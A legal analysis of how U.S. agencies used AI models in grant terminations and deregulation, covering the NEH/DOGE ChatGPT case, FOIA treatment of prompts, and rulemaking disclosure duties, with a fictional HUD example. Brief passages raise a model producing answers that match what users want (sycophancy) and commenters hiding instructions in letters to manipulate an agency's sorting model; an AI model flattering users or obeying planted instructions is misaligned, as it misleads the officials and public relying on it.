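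NEH staff first rated grants made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. They relied on short descriptions in a spreadsheet and did not read the grant applications.

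Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants that DOGE could cancel among those NEH's staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted in each grant's description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to respond factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and then explaining. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it.

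The model returned a yes for a project on how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. Its explanation only restated the project description and added "#DEI", and at about 178 characters, it exceeded the length limit. The model also returned a yes for digitizing Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979 because this would share "valuable cultural heritage". It flagged a discussion series about Chinese American veterans but cleared a war-literature program for veterans in West Texas because that program "focuses on veterans".

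McMahon suspected that ChatGPT generated reasons to cancel grants because the repeated requests indicated that its users wanted them. That is possible, given the research on models whose answers match what users want to hear, but nobody tested it in the case. The wording of the prompt may be enough to explain the answers. Almost any humanities project relates "at all" to a term as broad as DEI, and the prompt asked for the verdict before the reason.

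Fox copied the answers into the lists he sent to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, under the heading "DEI Rationale". McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written them. On April 1 he objected by email that there was no justification for canceling a grant if its rationale showed no DEI component. He added, "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. When lawyers later showed McDonald some of the rationales, he agreed that several did not support calling the grant DEI.

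DOGE staff wrote the termination notices, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside NEH's system. In one version, they told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that NEH was redirecting money toward the President's agenda. That version also cited an executive order that called for eliminating activities not required by statute, but it did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. The model's explanations had helped select the grants, but the agency did not give them as its reasons. Under *Chenery*, a court reviewing the notices would review the boilerplate about priorities and not the model's explanations, unless the challengers could show that the boilerplate was contrived.

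### From 27 documents to 3,700

In July 2025, before any discovery, McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations because she thought they probably violated the First Amendment. She did not think the plaintiffs had shown that they were likely to win their claim that DOGE had acted without legal authority. Nothing before her at that point described ChatGPT or detailed DOGE's role. *NEH Order* (2025), the July decision, noted only that the plaintiffs had received identical emails "purportedly signed" by McDonald.

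The government argued that Judge McMahon should decide the case on the administrative record. She disagreed in September 2025 because the lawsuit was mainly about the First Amendment and discovery is normal in such cases, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government filed and certified its record on September 29.

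That record contained 27 documents, all generated by NEH. On December 18, McMahon ruled that it contained "no contemporaneous explanation of how grants were selected for termination". It did not show who had applied any criteria or what information they had looked at. According to the Clearinghouse, the missing material included a spreadsheet that several agencies had edited together. McMahon held that the record should also include documents from DOGE, the White House budget office and the General Services Administration, because those offices had helped make the decision. That part of the ruling would be useful against an agency that let a DOGE team run its triage and then filed only its own documents.

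Four days later, McMahon (2025), in *Order*, called the government's record "far from complete" and found that the government had not reviewed its files in good faith. She gave it until January 16, 2026 to produce the rest and until January 30 to make four officials available for questioning (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *The Authors Guild v. NEH*, 2026). Fox testified on January 28 and McDonald on January 30 (American Historical Association, *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*). The government produced about 3,700 documents but withheld 96 as privileged. In February, McMahon ordered it to produce those too.

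A spreadsheet in the first production of the record already contained many of ChatGPT's rationales. They looked like notes that an employee had typed, and nothing in the record identified their source. This should worry anyone who challenges a rule, because someone could have read all 27 documents closely and seen the model's words without learning that a model had written them.

The fuller record changed the outcome on one claim. In July 2025, McMahon doubted that the plaintiffs would show that DOGE lacked authority, but in May 2026 she ruled for them on that point. The law had not changed, but she now had McDonald's email, the spreadsheets and the testimony.

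Some evidence was permanently lost because McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. McDonald set his to disappear after "a matter of days", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. McMahon criticized this but imposed no penalty, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep evidence from the court. The same test would probably apply to an employee who deleted a chat history with a model. Challengers with a weaker case would need the history more, but they would struggle to prove what it had contained.

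### What the May 2026 judgment decided

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment, because the government had canceled grants for their perceived association with DEI or the Biden administration. She also held that they violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. Finally, she held that DOGE had no statutory authority over the grants, which Congress had entrusted to NEH's chairperson. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from enforcing them, but did not order it to pay anyone.

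McMahon did not decide whether the terminations were arbitrary and capricious. In two emergency orders in 2025, one of them in the health research litigation before Judge Young, the Supreme Court had indicated that some APA challenges to canceled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. The Authors Guild plaintiffs conceded that the cases the government cited "appear to foreclose" their APA claims in McMahon's court. Since the other grounds justified the same relief, she left the APA claims undecided until the Supreme Court rules more fully. The judgment is therefore not precedent for the claim that an agency violates the APA by relying on ChatGPT.

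The terminations would almost certainly have failed review under *State Farm* if the judge had reached that question. The decision-makers had not looked at the applications, and they treated two similar programs for veterans differently without a reason related to the programs' merits. But these failures were so extreme that a ruling on them would have done little to show how a court would treat a careful agency.

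The government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this argument, writing that once the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, they become "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She compared the argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and to lawyers blaming AI for invented citations. "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument," she wrote. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that he had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's answer.

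This reasoning should apply to rules with little adjustment. If HUD repealed the record-keeping rule because a model misread the statute, it could not blame the model or the vendor. But an agency that takes responsibility for a model's output still needs a good reason for acting on it. McMahon treated ChatGPT's answers as the government's own and still found that they did not justify its actions.

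Her treatment of McDonald's signature is more open to dispute. He testified that he had been "the final decider", but he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and canceled others. McMahon concluded, "His signature did not transform DOGE's decision into an NEH decision". Challengers could quote that line against an official who signs a preamble without thinking about it. But McDonald had admitted in writing that DOGE was deciding, and DOGE had no legal power to do so. An official who simply trusts a model has not given the decision to anyone, so a court would need a different legal basis for objecting.

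The government appealed to the Second Circuit on July 6, 2026, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. ACLS, the lead plaintiff, has separately appealed to the same court over NEH offices and programs that the administration closed. The government's main threshold argument before McMahon was that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. If the Second Circuit agrees, it could throw out the judgment without discussing ChatGPT.

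### How far the case carries over to rules

A lawsuit over a repealed rule would avoid that jurisdictional problem, because the plaintiffs would not be seeking money under a contract. Justice Barrett, whose vote decided the health research order, thought district courts could probably hear an APA challenge to the agency guidance behind the terminations, even if they could not hear one to the terminations themselves. A challenge to a repeal would therefore get the arbitrary-and-capricious ruling that the humanities case never produced.

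The tenants would find it much harder to get evidence than the humanities plaintiffs did. The humanities plaintiffs had constitutional claims, which allowed them to seek discovery, and they had to prove the government's motive as part of those claims. Repealing a duty to keep repair records doesn't discriminate against anyone's opinions, so the tenants would have only an APA claim. They would first have to overcome the presumption that HUD's record was complete, and they would probably never question an official. The most helpful part of McMahon's December ruling for them is based on the APA, which requires the agency to include in the record what its decision-makers actually considered.

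The small number of documents, 27, was also suspicious in itself, since nobody could plausibly review 1,400 grants and produce so few. In a rulemaking, by contrast, HUD might file 4,000 pages of comments, a cost analysis, the inspection figures and a long preamble, and leave out a single spreadsheet. The judge would see a complete explanation and have no obvious reason to ask how the agency first picked the rule or who drafted the text.

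The missing spreadsheet may not matter if the preamble's reasons are good. But it would matter a great deal if HUD had told a model to find a reason for every deletion, or if a model had summarized the comments and left out the strongest objection, because neither problem would show in the preamble.

Where the tenants sue could also determine what they see. In Washington, under *Oceana*, HUD could treat the prompt and the model's recommendation as deliberative and say nothing about them. A judge in New York might make HUD list them, which would at least reveal that they exist. In either court, the tenants would need specific evidence to overcome the presumption, such as an invented citation, the same odd sentence in the preambles of several unrelated repeals, or an employee willing to talk. The humanities plaintiffs learned about the prompt after they had sued, but people who challenge a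 repeal will often have to find any prompt beforehand, usually through a FOIA request.

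## Are prompts and outputs protected from disclosure under FOIA?

People who suspect that an agency used a model to help repeal a rule can request the prompts under FOIA before they sue. They need not give a reason, and if the dispute reaches court, the agency must prove that an exemption covers what it withheld. The tenants would therefore not have to show that HUD's officials had considered a document, which they would have to do if they asked a judge to add it to the administrative record. Their main obstacle would be Exemption 5, which protects much of what officials write before they reach a decision. HUD has already relied on it to withhold prompts.

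### What HUD withheld

HUD refused to release more than 100 documents that Democracy Forward had requested about its use of AI, as WIRED's *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won't Say How* reported in July 2026. It disclosed file names and its reasons for withholding the files, but not their contents. HUD cited Exemption 5 for nearly all of them, often with familiar labels such as attorney-client privilege. For a handful it used new ones, including "draft of AI prompt". WIRED listed several of the files:

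| File name | HUD's reason for withholding it |
|---|---|
| GPT defined Econ Analysis approach 11 10 25.docx | "deliberative AI input" |
| Prompt.pdf | "deliberation of AI prompt" |
| DFR Template_Workflow Prompt Directory (3).pdf | "deliberation of regulatory changes" and "presidential communications privilege" |

The first file belonged to Scott Langmack, the DOGE team member who forwarded HUD's instructions to reviewers. Its name suggests the team was still working on AI-assisted economic analysis in November 2025. "DFR" probably stands for direct final rule, and a directory of prompts for a template seems to be a set of reusable instructions. HUD also withheld several regulatory analyses of its programs, but it is unclear whether AI was used in them.

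FOIA has nine exemptions, and none is specific to AI. In *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy*, a Freedom of the Press Foundation newsletter, Harper found no apparent Justice Department guidance or court precedent supporting HUD's labels. But HUD doesn't need an AI exemption if its prompts meet the ordinary tests for Exemption 5, which a court would apply regardless of how HUD labeled the files.

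### Whether a prompt is an agency record

FOIA applies only to agency records, which *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989) defines as material that an agency created or obtained and controls when the request arrives. "Prompt.pdf", saved in HUD's files, easily meets that test. A question that an employee typed into a chatbot and never saved is a harder case, because the only copy may be on the vendor's servers. Requesters also have no right under FOIA to records that the agency no longer has, so record-retention rules limit what they can get.

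Those rules come from a separate statute, the Federal Records Act. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that whether AI material is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it or saving it in an agency system. Using an AI system does not by itself create a record. Prompts that staff save and share for official purposes are probably records, as are outputs they save and use. Unused answers and chats that an employee keeps only as a reminder probably are not. An agency has not necessarily "received" text that merely remains on a platform such as ChatGPT.

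HUD's spreadsheet of recommendations would clearly be a record under this guidance, since staff circulated it and worked from it. The rationales that Justin Fox copied into the grant lists for NEH became part of agency business, but it is less certain whether the chats that produced them are records.

Agencies may also destroy some records quickly. According to the National Archives, an agency can discard a "transitory" record, one needed for less than 180 days, as soon as the agency no longer needs it. It can discard an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, once the later one exists. In the fictional timeline for the record-keeping rule, the model wrote its rationale on March 3, and the official signed the repeal on October 1, 212 days later. If staff treated the chat as an intermediary step toward the spreadsheet, they could have deleted it in March, seven months before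 the tenants saw the final rule. A FOIA request made before the deletion would probably have saved the chat, because agencies' FOIA regulations generally forbid destroying requested records.

### Whether the exchange stays inside the agency

Exemption 5 covers "inter-agency or intra-agency memorandums or letters" that a private party could not normally obtain in a lawsuit against the agency. The leading case on what counts as "inter-agency or intra-agency" is *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001). The Klamath Tribes had written to the Interior Department about how to divide scarce water in an Oregon river basin. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the exemption did not cover the letters, because the tribes were pressing their own claims against other water users. The Court contrasted the tribes with paid consultants, whose advice lower courts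 had treated as internal because consultants have no stake in the result.

The argument that a prompt sent to Google's Gemini has left the agency will probably fail. The model has no stake in whether landlords keep repair records, so it is more like a consultant than the competing water users in *Klamath*, and the files HUD withheld were in its own possession. A requester in Louisville, Kentucky, made a similar argument under state law about ChatGPT. The state's attorney general rejected it because the chats recorded the city's use of a software tool, not a conversation with an outsider. An argument based on *Klamath* would be stronger if a vendor had tailored a tool for an agency deciding whether to repeal rules on AI vendors.

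HUD's claims of presidential communications privilege are weaker. Unlike the deliberative privilege, this one can cover facts and final documents, but courts generally confine it to communications with the President and close White House advisers. Harper suspects that HUD invoked it because the prompts involved DOGE's main office, which treats its files as presidential records. Even if that office wrote the prompts, instructions for drafting housing rules do not look much like advice to the President. Proving that the White House wrote them could also create a new problem for HUD, since NEH lost the grants case partly because DOGE had made decisions that belonged to the agency.

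### Whether it came before the decision

The deliberative-process privilege, the part of Exemption 5 that matters most here, protects documents that are both predecisional and deliberative. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished documents written before a decision from those written after it in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). Sears, the retailer, had requested memoranda in which the general counsel's office of the National Labor Relations Board discussed whether to bring unfair-labor-practice cases. The Court ordered the agency to release memoranda explaining a decision not to bring a case, because that decision ended the matter. The agency could withhold memoranda explaining a decision to go ahead, because the Board would then hear the case.

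The Court reasoned that advice can improve or harm a decision only if it comes beforehand, so releasing later explanations does little damage. The public also has a stronger claim to those explanations because, the Court wrote, it is "vitally concerned" with the reasons that supplied the basis for a policy but "only marginally concerned" with reasons that could have supplied it and did not.

*Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021) concerned two wildlife agencies' draft opinions that a planned EPA rule on power plants' cooling water would endanger protected species. The EPA changed its plan, and the agencies never issued the drafts. SCOTUSblog's *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* summarizes the 7–2 holding that the privilege covers such drafts even if they reflect the agencies' last views about a proposal. According to the Justice Department's *The Supreme Court's Exemption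 5 Ruling*, the decision added no new factors to the test. The test depends on whether the agency had settled on the position. A model's analysis could therefore be predecisional even if it was the last thing anyone read before the official signed the repeal.

Timing usually helps the agency, but less clearly when the official had already decided on the repeal before telling a model to draft the strongest case for it. The privilege does not cover documents written "to support a decision already made", a phrase the D.C. Circuit has often used. HUD would answer, as it would to a *Chenery* challenge, that nothing was final until the official signed the repeal. It could add that working out how to explain a policy is a kind of deliberation. HUD would probably win this point, because courts have protected internal debates about how to present and defend a policy.

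Exemption 5 also covers attorney work product, which includes a lawyer's theories and strategy for a lawsuit. This protects a government lawyer who asks a model for arguments after the tenants sue, so the February 2 rationale in the fictional timeline would probably be exempt.

An agency must also correctly identify the decision a document contributed to. The D.C. Circuit's *CREW v. DOJ* (2022) concerned a 2019 memorandum to Attorney General William Barr about whether the evidence in Special Counsel Robert Mueller's report showed that President Trump had obstructed justice. The Justice Department told the trial court that the memorandum had helped Barr decide whether to prosecute. But the department had never considered prosecuting, because it believed the Constitution forbade charging a sitting president. Barr was actually deciding what to tell the public about the report. Advice on that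 decision might well have been privileged, but the department did not mention that decision until it had lost and appealed. The court ordered disclosure.

HUD's label "deliberative AI input" does not identify any decision. That does not defeat the privilege claim in a first response to a requester, because the agency can give a fuller explanation in court. HUD also does not have to show that a repeal followed, since the privilege covers ideas that the agency drops. But it would have to connect each prompt, or each group of similar prompts, to something it was actually considering. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the privilege would cover a purely academic exercise, such as a memo written out of curiosity about whether President Nixon had obstructed justice. Prompts that staff tried on old regulations just to see what the software could do might be treated the same way, unless HUD was deciding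 whether to adopt the software.

### Whether anyone was deliberating

A deliberative document reflects the "give-and-take" of consultation within the government. The deliberative process privilege lets officials speak frankly without fear of ridicule or reprisal. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told WIRED that an exchange between a person and a chatbot should not qualify because "AI systems, computers are not entitled to candor."

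HUD's best answer is that withholding prompts protects the thinking of the employee who writes them. Suppose a HUD lawyer types, "I'm worried that tenants use these records in court. How serious is that?" The question reveals a doubt about the repeal as clearly as an email to a colleague would. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, favors telling the public when AI has helped assess a policy. But he told WIRED that working through a problem can take several prompts and that much of this is deliberative. He pointed out that nobody discloses the Google searches they make while thinking about a policy.

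The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) accepts much of this argument. A requester had asked Louisville for every ChatGPT history from the mayor's office since January 2025. The attorney general upheld the city's refusal, comparing employees' inputs to the notes that start a drafting process. City policy required a person to review every output, so the attorney general treated each one as a preliminary draft. In a footnote, the attorney general added that a ChatGPT output could be a final document in other circumstances.

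HUD could point out that its staff were supposed to review everything the tool produced. But Kentucky's statute, unlike FOIA, explicitly exempts "preliminary drafts" and "notes." The D.C. Circuit held in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021) that a federal draft must also be deliberative in content, and it refused to protect draft slides that only described existing FBI policy. The Kentucky decision also relied on Louisville's written policy without examining whether staff had followed it.

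In 2025 two other cities, Everett and Bellingham in Washington State, gave a public radio reporter thousands of pages of employees' ChatGPT histories under the state's public records law. Like FOIA, that law protects drafts and recommendations, but generally only until the agency acts, while the federal privilege lasts for 25 years.

A one-off prompt like the lawyer's question has the best claim to protection because it records a person's thinking. A prompt like "Summarize section 5 in 100 words" has a weaker claim because it reveals almost nothing about anyone's views, and text pasted from a statute or published rule is not deliberative. FOIA requires agencies to release the parts of a document that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so HUD could not withhold 20 pages of regulations just because one sentence of opinion preceded them.

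Outputs are harder to classify. The usual definition of a deliberative document, one "prepared to help the agency formulate its position", does not require a human author, and a recommendation to delete a rule looks like advice. But the model's text doesn't contain anyone's candid advice. An output may still reveal what the employee was thinking, for instance if it begins "Here are the weaknesses in your plan to repeal the record-keeping rule." HUD could then argue for withholding the output to protect the person who asked. If a spreadsheet listed the model's answers to the same question about every section, those answers would reveal much less about an employee's thinking. The human reviewers' explanations of why they disagreed with the model, in the next column, would be the easiest part to protect.

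Courts have disagreed about whether FOIA protects earlier kinds of computer output. After the 1990 census, the Commerce Department used a statistical method to estimate how many people the count had missed, then decided not to adjust the official figures. Legislators in California and Florida requested the adjusted numbers. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit ordered the department to release the numbers to California's assembly because they would reveal little about how the secretary had decided. The Eleventh Circuit ruled against Florida's legislators the same year, treating the numbers as part of the deliberation over whether to adjust. HUD would have trouble withholding a column of "keep" and "delete" labels under the Ninth Circuit's approach, but would have a stronger case under the Eleventh Circuit's.

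A reusable template, such as a standing prompt that tells a model how to judge every regulation, is the strongest candidate for release. In *Sears*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that Exemption 5 does not protect an agency's "working law", the rules and interpretations it applies. FOIA separately requires agencies to publish "instructions to staff that affect a member of the public". A template that sets a "high threshold" for keeping rules and is applied to a thousand sections resembles both working law and staff instructions. Judge Young's distinction between guidance and deliberation in the health research case also supports release.

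HUD could respond that the template instructed software, not staff, and that it bound nobody because reviewers could overrule the results. This is a serious argument, since the template might only have produced suggestions, but it is weaker if staff rarely overruled them. The number of reversals would therefore help show whether the template was a brainstorming tool or HUD's policy. Even if the template was policy, HUD could fairly withhold earlier versions, because its staff might still have been debating the criteria.

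Some of the information in a log is factual, such as the date of a run, the model version, the temperature setting and the number of times staff repeated a prompt. In *Reporters Committee*, the D.C. Circuit held that agencies must generally disclose facts, and it denied protection to a form on which FBI staff could only list factual errors in a report and supply corrections. A log entry leaves about as little room for opinion. HUD might have to black out the text of some prompts, but it would struggle to justify withholding the time at which an official opened a draft. However, the log may no longer exist. The National Archives guidance does not treat an audit trail as a federal record merely because the system retains it, although the trail becomes one if the agency captures it for use in, for example, an investigation.

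### Whether release would cause harm

Since 2016, an agency that meets all these tests can withhold a record only if it also reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. Congress added this requirement because agencies were overusing exemptions, especially the deliberative-process privilege.

*Reporters Committee* is the leading example of an agency failing to show that disclosure would cause harm. In 2007 an FBI agent posed as an Associated Press employee to get a teenager who was sending bomb threats to click on a link. News organizations later requested records about the tactic. The D.C. Circuit agreed that drafts of an inspector general's report were privileged, but it did not let the government withhold them because the government's explanation of the harm was boilerplate that could apply to any draft. The agency had to show that release would impede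 its deliberations, not just that it could. The court did protect emails in which FBI Director James Comey and colleagues discussed how to respond to the controversy, because the risk of harm was obvious from the context.

The government gave a more successful explanation in the D.C. Circuit case *Amara Emuwa v. DHS* (2024). Asylum officers write assessments recommending whether to grant asylum, and four rejected applicants asked for theirs. An official explained that officers would be less frank about an applicant's credibility if they expected publication, and that applicants could use the assessments to invent better stories. The court found this specific enough and called the chilling of candid advice "the precise harm" that the privilege is meant to prevent.

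HUD could make a believable claim of this kind for some prompts. An official who follows Ascher's advice to ask a model for counterarguments may stop doing so if the tenants could quote the question "What is wrong with this repeal?" and the model's ten answers in their brief. The agency's decisions might then get worse. HUD would need a declaration explaining this for the particular prompts it withheld. The argument is weaker for a standing template, because staff need one to run the tool, and it has no force for the model, because publishing the answers would not change how it responds.

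HUD might have a stronger argument for withholding outputs under another purpose of the privilege, which is to avoid misleading the public with reasons that were not the agency's own. If the model recommended deleting the record-keeping rule because it had misread the statute, and HUD repealed the rule because inspectors never used the records, a reader of the output might think that HUD had misread the statute. This risk is real, but the D.C. Circuit gave no weight to a generic statement that releasing the inspector general's drafts could confuse the public. HUD could also prevent most of the confusion by stating that it had not adopted the output.

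An agency that uses a model to sort comments might worry that commenters would exploit a published prompt, perhaps by hiding instructions in their letters. The asylum case offers only limited support for withholding the prompt for this reason, because the agency there tied its concern about fraud to candor, saying that fraud would make officers even less willing to write frankly. Manipulating a sorting tool makes it less accurate but does not stop agency staff from speaking openly.

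### The adoption dilemma

*Sears* also held that even a privileged document loses its protection under Exemption 5 if the agency expressly adopts it, or incorporates it by reference, in a final decision. An agency that adopts a model's output as its reasons therefore can no longer use the privilege to keep that output secret, but under *Chenery* it cannot defend its decision in court with reasons from output it did not adopt.

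How much this matters depends on what the agency does with the text:

| What the agency does | Can the output supply its reasons? | Does the output lose the privilege? |
|---|---|---|
| States in the preamble that it relies on the model's analysis | Yes | Yes |
| Adopts the output in an internal memo that the official signs with the repeal | Possibly, though section 553 requires reasons in the rule itself | Yes |
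| Repeats the model's argument in the preamble without mentioning the model | Yes, because the argument is now the agency's | Probably not |
| Accepts the recommendation but writes different reasons | No, only the agency's own reasons count | No |
| Has a reviewer enter AGREE and never mentions the output again | No | No |

The third row shows the easiest way for HUD to avoid disclosure. In *Reporters Committee*, news organizations argued that any part of a draft that reached the final report was no longer privileged. The D.C. Circuit replied that this "makes little sense", because the public already had the final text and comparing it with the drafts would expose the deliberations. HUD could therefore copy the model's paragraph into the preamble, defend it as its own reasoning and still withhold the original output. The tenants could dispute the published argument under *State Farm*, but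 they would not learn that a model wrote it, what prompt HUD used, or whether the model had produced nine other rationales first.

An agency does not adopt a recommendation merely by agreeing with it. In *Renegotiation Board v. Grumman Aircraft*, decided the same day as *Sears*, a federal board had followed the recommendations in its staff's reports on defense contractors' profits. The Supreme Court held that the reports remained exempt because the board might have agreed with the result for other reasons. An AGREE in HUD's spreadsheet is equally ambiguous. An agency also does not adopt an output merely by boasting that it used AI.

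An agency may have to release a document if it publicly relies on the document's reasoning. In 2005 the Second Circuit ordered the Justice Department to release a legal memorandum on whether local police could enforce immigration law, because the attorney general and other officials had repeatedly cited its analysis to justify the department's new policy. If HUD's secretary told Congress that HUD was repealing rules because a model's analysis had shown that no statute required them, requesters would have a similar argument for releasing that analysis.

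The dilemma is hardest to avoid when the published explanation is inadequate. Suppose the preamble gives one vague sentence about burdens on owners, and HUD's lawyers want to show the court that the official had adopted the model's fuller rationale in a memo on October 1. They cannot rely on the memo as the agency's reasons and also claim that it is merely advice. Nor can an agency cite a model's analysis as evidence in its preamble and also claim that the analysis is merely advice.

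An agency that adopts a model's output does not necessarily have to disclose the prompt, because the prompt is a separate document. A court could order HUD to release a rationale but let it withhold the prompt. Requesters might reply that an output that refers to "the criteria provided" incorporates those criteria by reference, so an agency that adopts the output also adopts the criteria. That argument follows from *Sears*, but it depends on the output mentioning the criteria, and an agency can instruct the model not to mention them.

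### The lawsuits so far

Democracy Forward has filed at least two lawsuits that could test these questions. Its *Administration is Violating Public's Right to Know How AI is Being Used* announced a case against HUD and the State Department over requests that began in March 2025. The suit seeks, among other things, records of how HUD used AI to propose repeals. The timeline on the group's *FOIA Lawsuit* page lists only the complaint.

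The second case, *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), also names HUD, the General Services Administration and the White House budget office. The requests cover the use of AI in deregulation and the AI inputs and outputs behind Schedule F, a plan to remove job protections from many federal employees in policy roles. In an answer filed on January 30, 2026, the government admitted that none of the four agencies had decided on the requests by the time Democracy Forward sued. FOIA normally gives agencies 20 working days to decide. The government also asserted that exemptions may apply and that the requests may be too vague or too burdensome, but did not explain why any particular prompt would be exempt. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling yet on whether prompts are exempt.

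If HUD defends its withholdings in court, it will have to file sworn declarations describing the documents and the harm that release would cause. Democracy Forward will have to argue without having seen the files. "Prompt.pdf" could be one employee's rough experiment or the instructions used to produce a thousand recommendations, and whether HUD can withhold it should probably depend on which it is. The judge can settle the matter by reading the file in private. In the Barr case, the trial judge did so over the Justice Department's objection and found that the memorandum was about a different decision from the one the department had described.

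## What agencies must disclose and document while making a rule

A FOIA lawsuit can take years, but comment periods often last only 30 or 60 days. If HUD proposes to repeal the record-keeping rule, the tenants need to learn about a model's part in the proposal while HUD is still taking comments. Section 553 lets the public submit data but does not expressly require an agency to disclose its own, and it does not mention AI. Any general duty to disclose a model's work would have to come from a line of court decisions that began with a case about dust from cement plants.

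### The duty to disclose critical facts

In 1971 the EPA limited dust emissions from new cement plants, relying partly on tests at existing ones. Manufacturers could not get the test results and procedures in time to comment on them. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent the limits back to the agency, objecting to rules based on critical data "known only to the agency". Crews explains in *Agencies, Not Courts, Should Develop Administrative Common Law for AI* that the doctrine from this case now covers "critical factual material" on which an agency relies, including staff reports and technical studies. Commenters need that material to tell the agency where its facts are wrong.

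Two later D.C. Circuit decisions show how far the duty can reach. In 2007 the court vacated a provision letting truckers drive 11 hours a day, because regulators had not disclosed in time how they calculated crash risk. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the Federal Communications Commission had published staff studies of radio interference with parts blacked out. The court held that an agency could not rely on a study while showing the public only selected parts of it.

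A forecast written by a model fits this doctrine best. Suppose HUD used a model to estimate that the repeal would save each owner six hours a year, and cited that figure in its proposal. Crews thinks such an output is plausibly equivalent to a staff report, so HUD would have to publish its substance. The trucking case suggests that HUD might also have to publish the method behind it, which for a language model would be the prompt and the data that HUD supplied.

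A model's summary of the comments probably falls outside the duty to disclose, because the comments are already public. The D.C. Circuit has also refused to require "transparent explanations" of an agency's behind-the-scenes work with the record. In addition, staff normally summarize the comments after the comment period ends, so the tenants could respond to the summary only if HUD reopened the docket.

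Crews regards a demand for prompts as an extension of *Portland Cement*. That is right for a standing prompt that only sorted rules, but less clearly right for a prompt that produced a number HUD relies on. The model's identity is even harder to call critical factual material, because the name gives no information about housing. The identity would matter if HUD defended the repeal by citing the tool's accuracy, since commenters would then need to know which tool HUD had tested and how.

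The disclosure doctrine helps challengers least when an agency uses a model for ordinary triage. A finding that no statute requires a rule is a legal conclusion, which the tenants can check by reading the statute. If HUD skips notice and comment for good cause, there is no comment period in which to disclose anything. Even when an agency withholds something important, courts generally expect challengers to show what they would have said about it.

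### Whether courts should extend the duty

Courts may stop following *Portland Cement*. In *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts may not, except in rare cases, require more procedure than the APA does. It reversed the D.C. Circuit, which had overturned a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule on nuclear waste because it found the Commission's procedures inadequate, although they met the requirements of section 553.

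Then-Judge Brett Kavanaugh applied that reasoning in a separate opinion in the radio case, writing that *Portland Cement* "cannot be squared with the text" of the APA. Section 553 requires an agency to describe its proposal but not to release its studies. Defenders of the doctrine answer that the right to comment means little if the public cannot see the facts, so courts are only enforcing the right that Congress created. The dispute matters less for many Clean Air Act rules, because that statute requires the EPA to summarize its data and methods of analysis when it proposes a rule.

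Crews warns that each attempt to extend *Portland Cement* to AI gives the Supreme Court another chance to abolish the doctrine. Crews also doubts that judges understand the technology better than anyone else, and would have them wait for agencies to develop customs, then enforce them. The textual basis is section 559 of the APA, which preserves "additional requirements" that are "recognized by law". Courts have long given legal force to established customs, so a custom of disclosure could become such a requirement. Crews's example is the 30-day comment period, which the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, has long recommended as a minimum. Agencies largely adopted it, and courts now use it as a benchmark.

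Courts have some reason to wait before writing a disclosure rule. The White House has already replaced its 2024 guidance on using and buying AI, and a rule based on the models of 2023 would look dated by now.

But nondisclosure may become standard practice before disclosure does. Agencies "do not acknowledge their use of AI in specific rulemakings", and readers may not detect text that a model wrote, according to Dooling's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). People who suspect that an agency used AI may have to sue to find out. Skerry (2026), in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites an October 2025 lawsuit in which a student legal group sought to learn how much the Education Department had used AI in rulemaking. Agencies may also never have created some of the records that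 would show their AI use. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that fail to create these records shield their decisions from oversight.

Crews could answer that agencies' silence is not a custom, because Crews defines a custom as something people follow because they feel obliged to, and no agency claims a duty to stay silent. Courts then would not enforce silence, but they would have nothing else to enforce. Agencies also cannot copy each other's good practices if none of them publishes any.

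### What the Administrative Conference has recommended

Crews expects the Conference's studies to inform the custom, and the Conference has already made one recommendation on the subject. ACUS's *79th Plenary Session* (2023) scheduled 75 minutes of debate on a proposal about AI in retrospective review, the process of checking whether existing rules still make sense, and the Conference adopted the proposal that June. Skerry quotes its advice that agencies use algorithmic tools to find rules that are "outmoded or redundant" or contain typographical errors or wrong cross-references.

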